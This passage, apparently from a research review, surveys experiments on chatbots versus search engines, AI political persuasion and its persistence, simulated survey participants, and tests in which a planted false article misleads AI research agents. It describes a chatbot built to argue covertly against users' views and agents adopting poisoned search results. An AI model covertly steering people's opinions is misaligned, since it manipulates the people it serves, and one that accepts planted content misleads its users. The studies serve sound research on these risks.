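Yu and colleagues' results may not contradict Melumad and Yun's. With about 97 people per group, Yu and colleagues could easily have missed an effect below d = 0.4. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and a person can list as many arguments as before and still give worse advice. Most adults already know the main arguments about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool. Where participants lived might also matter, since 70% of Yu and colleagues' sample lived in Sub-Saharan Africa.

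Small effects require much larger samples. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested a purpose-built fact-checking chatbot on about 2,200 people in three countries. The chatbot immediately improved their ability to tell true from false claims by d = 0.097, but the advantage was gone a week later. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,700 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

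The British trial and the narrow search studies are compatible, because search engines and chatbots could both move people towards whatever their queries favoured and still leave the two groups equally accurate on average. Leung and Urminsky's results also suggest that content matters more than the choice of tool. Replacing narrow results with broad or opposing ones, in a custom search engine or chatbot, typically moved beliefs by d = 0.3 to 0.4. (The paper reports d = 1.97 for its food and drink study, but the accompanying test implies about 0.35.) None of the live comparisons measured confirmatory querying, which Sharma and colleagues found was more common with chat in their closed corpus.

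The results for time do conflict. Chat users in Yu and colleagues' study averaged 479 seconds on the task, compared with 329 for search users. In the British trial, chat users were faster, taking about 18 minutes for two topics, compared with 20 for search users. Low statistical power can't easily explain a gap of 150 seconds in the opposite direction. GPT-5 mini may have given longer answers than the older models, or people may have treated the tasks differently. Chatbots don't save time with every model and task.

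### When opposite effects cancel out

A chatbot can supply better information than a search engine and also encourage people to read it less critically. Let A(c, f) be the average accuracy of people who get content c through interface f. A live comparison measures

A(AI, chat) − A(web, links) = [A(AI, chat) − A(web, chat)] + [A(web, chat) − A(web, links)].

The first bracket is the effect of the AI's content, and the second is the effect of the chat interface, including how people read and what they check. The live comparison measures only the total, so it can't distinguish effects of +5 and −5 points from two effects of zero. If the effects are +5 and −5, a company could help its users by keeping the content and changing the interface, but that change wouldn't help if both effects are zero.

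Some evidence suggests that the interface effect is negative. Jaidka and colleagues describe an experiment with 894 people in the United States and India in which a chatbot and a static list gave the same political information. The chatbot's users felt more confident but were worse at recognising misinformation. Melumad and Yun's experiment with identical facts also suggests a negative effect, although it measured depth of knowledge.

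It is less clear whether the AI's content is better. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine systems on yes-or-no questions from real search logs. Search engines, language models and AI summaries were about equally accurate when they gave a definite answer, but the language models failed to give one much more often. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all of 27 models produced a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. A chatbot could still teach people more in the time they are willing to spend. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding chat to a search engine increased immediate learning even though people opened fewer results.

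So cancellation is plausible in the British trial, but its data can't show whether it happened. Effects can also cancel across topics or people. A chatbot that improved knowledge of immigration and worsened knowledge of climate change by the same amount would appear harmless on average.

### Tools that change between studies

Both sides of the British comparison have since changed. Luettgau and colleagues note that newer chatbots can usually search the web, which those in their trial did not do, and that most search engines now add AI summaries. Many people given a search engine may therefore never reach a website. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website. A new trial comparing chatbots with search engines would partly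 compare one AI answer with another.

Tools can also vary within a study. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that generative search was less consistent than traditional search when the same query was repeated. When Leung and Urminsky tried Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, it rewrote "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it didn't broaden every query. A researcher who assigned people one-sided search terms on such a tool might unknowingly give some of them balanced results. Even the custom search engines depended on Google for their results. The connection to Google failed during the study that mixed narrow and broad results, and the researchers couldn't recruit the number of people they had preregistered.

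A failed replication of the British trial would be even harder to interpret than a failed replication of a study that used only a live assistant, because the web and people's search habits might have changed as well as the models. Repeating live comparisons is still useful for monitoring how current products compare, as long as researchers treat each round as a new measurement and not as a replication.

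## Field experiments and the gap from laboratory results

The comparisons of live tools used real products, but the researchers still chose the topics and paid people to look into them. At home, people ask a chatbot about things like dinner or a spreadsheet, and may rarely ask about politics. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a tool and then let them use it as they like. This increases ecological validity, but the researchers lose control over what each person reads.

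### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested a field treatment and a laboratory-style one in a single preregistered experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three arms. The first arm used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

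Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Most comparisons of laboratory and field effects use separate studies, which differ in their participants, topic, year and questions. Any of these differences could explain why one effect is larger. The arms of this experiment did not differ in these ways. The overt arm also shows that the participants could be persuaded and that the questions could detect it, so fixed opinions or an insensitive survey can't explain the covert chatbot's tiny effect. The overt arm's effect of 0.36 is typical of laboratory results and almost the same as that of the dialogues about unfolding conspiracy theories.

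The two treatments still differed in several ways. The covert one had to wait for an opening, while the overt one was guaranteed. If people answered the survey soon after the overt conversation, its effect had little time to fade, whereas some of the covert arguments could have been weeks old. Concealment itself probably also weakens the effect. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, telling the model to avoid being noticed roughly halved its effect on what people chose, which is still much less than a tenfold reduction.

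Interpreting the result depends mostly on how often the policy came up. The figure of 0.034 is an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the topic arose for a share q of them, and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the average effect on those who heard its arguments was 0.034 / q. If q was 50%, that effect was 0.07, which is weak. If q was 10%, it was 0.34, and the covert arguments worked about as well as the overt ones but few people heard them. These two cases have very different implications for a topic that people ask about every day.

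Suppose the three arms were of equal size, about 1,050 people each, and adjusting for earlier answers removed 64% of the variance. The standard error would be about 0.026, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. An experiment of this size therefore can't easily distinguish 0.034 from zero, but it can rule out anything close to 0.36.

The chatbot also argued against each person's prior view, so the experiment tested whether a covert assistant can convert opponents. A real manipulator would push everyone in one direction, and might gain more by strengthening supporters' views and getting them to act. One economic policy also can't represent all subjects, since people may have firmer views on abortion and much weaker ones on a local planning dispute.

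### Exposure, effect and persistence

The gap between the laboratory and ordinary life has three parts: how many people meet the content, how much it moves them when they do, and how much of that movement lasts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, build on an older distinction from political science, in which a person must first receive a message and can only then accept it. Laboratory studies guarantee the first step and measure the second. With persistence added, the average lasting effect on a population is approximately

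exposure × immediate effect × share that lasts.

The table uses invented numbers on a 0–100 attitude scale.

| Setting | Share who meet the content | Immediate effect (points) | Share that lasts | Average lasting effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, measured at once | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Campaign chatbot that texts voters | 2% | 12 | 15% | 0.036 |
| Assistant that people ask for advice | 60% | 3 | 50% | 0.9 |

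The campaign chatbot is as persuasive as the one in the laboratory, but its effect on the electorate is more than 300 times smaller than the laboratory effect. The advice assistant has 25 times the campaign chatbot's overall effect, although it is a quarter as persuasive per conversation. Doubling the campaign chatbot's persuasiveness would add 0.036 points, but its exposure has far more room to grow and could in principle rise fiftyfold.

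Multiplying the three numbers assumes that the people who meet the content are as easy to persuade as everyone else, which is often false. It also treats exposure as a single event. Suppose someone meets the content weekly, each exposure adds 1 point, and 80% of the accumulated effect survives to the next week. After n exposures the effect is (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (1 − 0.8), which is 4.2 points after eight weeks and never exceeds 5. Even this estimate may be too high, because the gains from repeated biased rankings had nearly stopped by the third search.

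Getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot is hard. Chen and colleagues advertised one through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offered $1 for a conversation. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimate that reaching 130 million American adults this way would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 extra supporters.

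Chen and colleagues also estimate that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. This comparison strongly favours the chatbot because it assumes that chatbots keep their whole survey-experiment effect in the real world, while advertisements keep only 1%. The 1% figure was the lowest answer from 12 academics and campaign practitioners who were asked how much of that effect a YouTube advertisement would keep. Their answers ranged up to 60%, with a median of 14%. Using the median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter ($100 / 14), far less than the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that they may overstate what chatbots achieve, since participants recruited through Prolific engaged more readily than those who came from Meta.

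### The size of laboratory effects and how fast they fade

In those 2025 experiments, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer leading models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. So Kalla's doubts about effects in the field don't come from failing to find them in the laboratory.

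In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four preregistered experiments. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, talked to a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

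The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
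|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI was held to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Outside the laboratory, extra claims can persuade only people who read them. The typical conversation in the experiment lasted 14 minutes, whereas people who skim a chatbot's answer while cooking may take in little of the extra material.

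In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so 14% of it remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. An effect still present after so long is hard to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers. But the interval is wide, and the true share that lasted could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. (The 14% has nothing to do with the experts' 14%, which was a guess about advertisements.)

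If the overt conversation in Kalla's experiment faded at the same rate, its effect would eventually shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05 standard deviations. That is not far from the covert chatbot's 0.034, although the covert effect would presumably fade as well. Persistence could therefore explain much of the gap that people tend to attribute to exposure.

How much of an effect seems to last also depends on the survey question. In an experiment on whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot moved a three-question index by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later the effect was 0.206 points, so 57% remained. When they counted only the share of participants who supported the tuition policy, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so 38% remained.

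### Changing minds and getting people to act

Elections and protests depend on what people do, which changes in attitude predict poorly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The study gathered 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

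The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The control group had the same opportunity to sign, so being offered the petition can't explain the increase. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither figure is strong evidence by itself, because with 15 conditions an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the range is wider. The strategies also differed little in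 how many signatures they gained, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

Other results from the same experiments are further evidence that changing attitudes is separate from getting people to sign. Conditions in which people felt they had learned more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment), but they did not produce more signatures (r = −0.15). In the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for increasing signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine every technique raised signing by 23.7 points.

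An exploratory analysis suggests why. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing among people who did. Kalla's covert chatbot tried only to convert opponents, so its small effect on attitudes does not show whether a similar chatbot could get supporters to sign, donate or vote.

Effects on actions fade as well. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. However, persistence matters less for one-off acts than for opinions, because a signature stays on a petition even if the signer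 soon loses enthusiasm.

### Hiding Google's AI summaries

Kalla's team had to supply its own chatbot, but a browser extension lets researchers alter a product that people already use. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and observed their browsing for up to two weeks. They accepted only people who mainly used Google and Chrome. To exclude those who used their computers mostly for surveys, the extension checked each person's history for at least 10 visits to Google and at least 25 different websites in the previous 20 days.

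The extension randomly assigned 36% of participants to ordinary Google and another 36% to Google without AI summaries, which it deleted as each page loaded. It moved the remaining results up to fill the space, so nothing looked broken. In the endline survey, participants generally didn't recognise what the researchers had changed, which makes a demand effect unlikely.

AI summaries appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links when the summary was shown and 0.61 when it was hidden, so summaries cut clicks by 38%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. People whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches and searched just as often. In a later article with slightly updated figures, Agarwal and Sen add that links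 inside the summaries received only about 8% of all clicks.

Forcing AI on people worked less well than taking it away. The remaining 28% of participants had every Google search redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page. Many left, and many others installed additional extensions to avoid the redirect. Those who stayed were no longer a random group, so the researchers treat that arm as exploratory.

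None of these outcomes measures belief, since someone who clicks fewer links may be better informed, worse informed or neither. Researchers who added a belief measure would have to deal with how few participants search for any given topic. Suppose 5% of participants search for raw milk during the study, and a summary shifts the beliefs of those who see it by 0.25 standard deviations, about the effect that Xu and colleagues found on their mock results page. Averaged over all participants, the effect is 0.0125 standard deviations, and detecting it in a simple comparison would take around 100,000 people per arm.

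The extension records each query, so researchers could avoid this problem by surveying only the people who search for the topic, starting from their first relevant query. They typed that query before any summary could influence them, so random assignment would still make the two groups comparable. But if a question about raw milk appeared seconds after they searched for it, participants would soon guess what the study was about. A survey a few days later, with raw milk as one subject among many, would be safer.

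### Do laboratory effects overstate the risk?

Participants in a laboratory study have already agreed to listen. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the easy part and attention the bottleneck.

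The best argument for this reading is that people with strong reasons to use persuasive AI have had trouble finding an audience. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at a firm that specialises in AI texting gave a higher response rate of 5 to 10%, which still means that at least nine in ten voters did not reply. The partner also has an obvious interest in reporting a high rate.

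Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because an advertisement made with AI isn't a conversation, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a half-point shift would be undetectable within a four-point polling error.

Those who take the laboratory results more seriously can reply that the results measure how much AI can change beliefs when people are exposed to it, much as a drug trial that makes sure patients take the pill measures what the drug can do. Today's low exposure reflects how people currently use AI, which can change faster than human psychology. Kalla's collaborators wrote in 2025 that the risk was likely to increase as more people used chatbots. Some exposure is already high and doesn't require consent. Google decides when an AI summary appears,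 and a company that slanted its summaries would reach people as they asked about the subject, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for people to bring it up.

According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, a realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, but even shifts that small can matter a great deal in close races. Kalla's 1-point effect concerned a policy and may not differ from zero, but if it were real and applied to votes, campaigns would pay a lot for it.

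The field evidence favours the first reading for unsolicited political messages. It is much less informative about questions that people bring to an assistant themselves, where they want an answer and may act on it. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) studied this kind of use in a survey of about 4,000 Americans. They randomised who received information about past inflation and who talked for up to five minutes with an AI assistant about what inflation meant for their spending and saving. Most people asked about their household budget, and the AI generally recommended cutting back.

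The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation translated into planned and actual spending. It had little effect on their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation or their understanding of economic concepts, so an experiment that measured only those would have found almost nothing. Because the researchers arranged the conversations, this study, too, measures what AI advice can do, not how often people would seek it.

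## Simulated participants and artificial webs

Most of these experiments needed hundreds or thousands of paid participants, and testing a different set of documents means recruiting again. Language models could do some of this work. A model can play a participant by reading the material and reporting what a particular person would think afterwards. It can also write the material, including a whole artificial web about things that don't exist. So far, models look much better suited to writing the material than to playing the participant.

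### Simulating 391 people one at a time

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), read three comments taken from a Reddit forum, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were. The researchers had selected three sets of comments per topic, one mostly in favour, one mostly against and one more neutral, and randomly assigned each person one set. (The ratings measure attitudes more than beliefs, although the paper calls them beliefs.)

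Six models then simulated every participant on every topic, which produced 1,173 matched pairs of answers for each model. The prompt included the statement and comments the person had seen, their first rating, their familiarity with the topic, and a profile of their demographics and personality.

| Model | Average human rating minus simulated rating | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
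| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama's average was significantly wrong after correction for testing six models. GPT-5 Mini had the most accurate average because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but its errors on individuals were the second largest. A useful comparison would be a forecast that nobody changes their mind. Its average error would equal the average size of the human shifts, and since people often kept their first rating, it could plausibly be as accurate as some of the models.

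The models gave too many neutral answers and mostly too few at the ends of the scale. They also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Real participants tended either to keep their rating or to change it a lot, much like the people who judged ages from photographs with an AI's advice. A simulation can therefore match the average change in ratings and still give the wrong number of people persuaded.

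The models were no better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing. The average correlation between human and simulated rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 would be an identical order. This is partly because people disagreed with each other so much that no single ranking could have predicted their choices well. But the models ranked the same comments highly regardless of which person they were simulating, so a researcher who used them to pick the strongest arguments would see a consensus that real readers don't share.

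A larger test on the same forum had similar results. Posters there mark replies that changed their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models to judge 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. The models saw the two replies separately. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Some of the unsuccessful replies may have gone unread, in which case even a perfect judge of arguments would have made mistakes.

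### Why the starting view matters more than a profile

When Pohl and colleagues withheld the first ratings and had the models guess them from the rest of the information, all six models got the distribution of those ratings wrong. The models' final ratings were then significantly wrong too. Removing the demographic and personality details but keeping the real first rating made no consistent difference in the three models tested.

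This is partly because three Reddit comments rarely change anyone's rating much, so a person's first rating is a good predictor of their last. When a model is given the first rating, matching the final one is therefore weak evidence that it can predict persuasion. The profiles could add little, because almost none of the demographic and personality traits predicted how much real participants' ratings changed.

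*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) offers a more general explanation. It splits each survey answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from that average. The models predicted the averages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 across 133 questions. But they explained only 2.2% of the variation in deviations when given a person's demographics, and 4.4% when given a full record of the person's earlier survey answers. In all four datasets, predicting the human average for everyone was more accurate than using the model, although researchers need real answers to calculate that average.

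The deviations were partly stable. In one dataset, people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation persisted. Most of that was specific to the combination of person and question. For example, someone who distrusts most medicines may have few concerns about Ozempic, which a general profile won't show. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of this specific part, while the model recovered about 10%. A starting view helps so much because it is an earlier answer to the same question.

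### Errors over several rounds

Many simulations have models discuss a topic for several rounds, with each round starting from the views the models reported in the last. Pohl and colleagues warn that such a simulation will drift away from human behaviour, although they infer this from a single round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model leaves everyone 10% closer to neutral in each round than real people would be. The simulated views would be 59% (0.9⁵) as far from neutral as they should be after five rounds and only 12% after 20, so an error too small to notice in one round would eventually remove most of the disagreement.

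*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 2,788 Americans in short discussions in groups of four and had models simulate each person. The models made larger errors when they continued from their own earlier messages than from what real people had written. The simulated groups also agreed too readily. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among humans and by 0.34 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. Training that model on human discussions reduced the fall to 0.06.

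Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, also found too much conformity. They used 12 models to simulate 341 participants from an earlier study. In 11 of the models, the simulated participants' changes of opinion followed the views of others more closely than the real participants' changes had. The difference was significant in eight models.

Simulated participants' answers can also change without any discussion. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten simulated people answer the same questions about electric-car subsidies over 20 rounds. With no discussion, the standard deviation of their opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.60 when GPT-4.1 played them and fell to 0.14 when Claude Opus 5 did. Opinions in a simulated control group could therefore shift even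 if its members read nothing. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which model was more lifelike. However, a finding from one model may not hold for another.

### The Synthetic Web

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used GPT-5 to build four artificial webs for testing AI agents, which are models that can search and read on their own before answering. The webs contain 15,476 articles on 77 sites in total. For each web, GPT-5 invented topics and organisations, then a set of websites such as news outlets, blogs and conspiracy sites. The researchers made 43% of the sites unreliable. For each topic, GPT-5 wrote a timeline of facts, articles from different perspectives, and specific false claims. The researchers kept a list of the facts, so they knew the correct answer to every question.

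The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without searching. GPT-5 tried each question four times without access to the articles, and they dropped any question it answered correctly at least twice. This left 587 questions. One is about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents, which several independent articles correctly give as $2.5 million.

Each agent answered under two conditions. In one, the search engine returned its ordinary ten results. In the other, the researchers placed a false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search's results. For the invented law, the article cited a made-up review and gave the fine as $8.7 million. The true articles were still available, and agents had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

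*DRNOISE* (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. It added one false document to a fixed collection in which the models had to piece together the true answer from several records. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both tests.

| Test and model | Without the added document | With one false document added |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Web, GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| Synthetic Web, o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
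| Synthetic Web, o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| Synthetic Web, GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| DRNoise, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DRNoise, GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| DRNoise, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |

In the Synthetic Web, GPT-5 made about as many searches and reads with the false article (6.6 on average) as without it (6.5), so it doesn't seem to have looked harder when sources conflicted. The agents also remained confident in their wrong answers. Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition, so their results can't be used to measure the effect of the false article.

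Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents trust whatever comes first. Their experiment can't test this, because the false article was either at the top or absent. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of false documents in the results. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when these documents were at the front, 65.5% when they were spread out and 64.5% when they were at the back. The agents and questions differed from Shah and Ozgur's, but the similar rates make position an unlikely explanation for most of the collapse.

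People did far better in a small test of whether the questions could be answered. On 50 questions from one world, they were right 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. Since 93% of 50 isn't a whole number, some questions probably had more than one response. The researchers had told participants that the world was invented and any source might be false. Participants also answered the same questions under both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer. The test shows that people could do the task, but it doesn't measure how a false source affects people who use a search engine without a warning.

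### Invented entities in human experiments

Human experiments could use the Synthetic Web's list of facts, its pairs of worlds that differ by one article, and above all its invented entities. No reader can already know about an invented law, and no model can have been trained on facts about it, so any claim about the law that isn't in the documents must be made up. This addresses the problem in the search and chat experiments, where models added facts from their training. Invented entities also give participants a similar starting point, which makes it easier to calculate what they should believe.

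Psychologists already use invented settings to study how AI affects people's judgments. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a medical setting, a set of tissue images and a biased AI adviser, partly so that prior knowledge would not affect the results. People who had worked with the adviser kept making its errors after it was removed. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, the participants were physicians, and a fictional classification system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them.

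Researchers could adapt the Synthetic Web's filter by asking a separate group of people, before they read anything, to rate how likely each claim is to be true. If the average is far from 50%, people are bringing in knowledge or assumptions from elsewhere. This will happen even with invented topics. For example, someone who distrusts drug companies will distrust the maker of an invented drug.

Another method starts from real questions and changes the names and facts. *ReSeek* (2025) turns Taylor Swift into "Lila Starling", writes encyclopedia articles about Starling, and adds them to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each question keeps its original structure but gets a new answer. In a human experiment, this method could preserve the structure of a real controversy, provided participants didn't recognise it.

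GPT-5 doesn't generate the same articles twice, even from the same random seed, and Shah and Ozgur haven't fully released their articles because they fear others would use the method to produce misinformation. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) instead generates fictional people and their relationships from rules and templates. This makes every answer checkable, but articles about these relationships give readers little to form an opinion about.

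Invented entities are also no longer unknown once they reach the public web. A Swedish researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put material about it online. Chatbots then presented it to users as a real illness, Smithsonian Magazine reported. An experimenter who publishes study materials that name an invented drug may have to invent another for the next study.

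### What simulation can and can't do

Simulated readers are good for piloting. A researcher can send agents through a new corpus overnight to find questions with no answer, articles that contradict each other by accident, and documents the search engine never returns. The researcher can also use models to find survey questions that are confusing or that nearly everyone will answer the same way. The researcher can check each of these faults directly, so it doesn't matter much whether the model behaves like a person.

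Simulated answers are a poor basis for choosing a sample size. In the main dataset that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of simulated answers was typically 0.63 times that of human answers. The number of people needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who relied on the simulated figure would recruit only about 40% of the people required (0.63² ≈ 0.40).

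Simulation also can't replace measuring how far people's beliefs change. There is some support for using models to predict the direction of an effect. Pohl and colleagues cite a large replication project in psychology and management in which models reproduced the effects but exaggerated their size. A model's errors cancel out of the difference between two arms only if they are the same in both, and exaggerated effects mean that they were not.

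However, the errors in their own study varied by topic and by set of comments, and cancelled out only in the overall average. In a persuasion experiment, the comments are the treatment, so an error that differs between sets becomes part of the estimated effect. Question wording caused similar errors. When Gemini simulated people who had seen a statement in favour of basic income, their support fell by 0.54 points, compared with only 0.05 for those who had seen the opposite statement. Among real participants, support fell by 0.43 and 0.36 points respectively, and the difference was not detectable.

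Giving the model each person's real starting view makes its answers more accurate. But the researcher has to recruit people to learn their starting views, and could then just have them read the material and ask them again.

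## What a reusable test infrastructure would need

Most teams behind these experiments built their own search page or chatbot, picked their own topics and wrote their own questions. When two results conflict, as they did on whether chat saves time, any of these differences could be the reason. Friese, Kruff and colleagues (2026) note in *LISP* that researchers who study search usually rebuild interfaces and logging software from scratch, because other people's are hard to adapt. A shared infrastructure would let a new team change one part of an existing experiment and keep the rest the same.

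The specification below is a synthesis. Several tools supply parts of it, but no source proposes the whole.

### Documents, search and model

The infrastructure first needs a versioned set of documents, so that correcting or removing a document creates a new version and leaves the old one available. Each document needs labels for stance, quality and date. Without them, nobody can check whether a slanted set is also newer or better written than a balanced one.

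*Navigating the Thin Line* shows what graded labels make possible. It used a public set of 1,453 search results on atheism, intellectual property rights and school uniforms, each with a viewpoint rating on a seven-point scale. The researchers picked 40 results per topic, in a balanced mix from strong to neutral, and computed rankings with a chosen amount of bias. If a participant typed a new query, the page could show a different ranking with the same amount of bias, which adds realism with little loss of control. But two articles with the same viewpoint rating may differ greatly in quality. Raters may also disagree about what counts as neutral, so the infrastructure should keep every rater's score as well as the average.

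Researchers also have to freeze the search index, which a search tool uses to match queries to documents. Keyword search is easy to preserve. Friese and colleagues' platform, also called LISP, ranks results with BM25, a standard formula based on the words that a query and a document share. Searching by meaning is harder to preserve because a model has to turn every new query into numbers before the tool can compare it with the documents. Shah and Ozgur's Synthetic Web combines both methods, and its search by meaning depends on a model that OpenAI hosts. If OpenAI withdrew that model, researchers would still have every article but couldn't run new queries in the same way. They can avoid this problem by using a model that they can download and keep.

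Researchers need to save the chatbot's exact model version, its full instructions, the settings that control the randomness of its wording, and the rule that picks passages for it. Otherwise, a replication could fail just because the second team ran a different chatbot. They should also save the display settings. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (Bermudez Schettino, Dasmeh and Brinkmann, 2025) describes a tool that puts a chatbot inside an online survey. The tool reveals each answer at 20 milliseconds per character, so complete answers took a median of 12.5 to 16.1 seconds to appear in the paper's tests. A researcher who copied the prompt but displayed answers all at once would be running a slightly different experiment.

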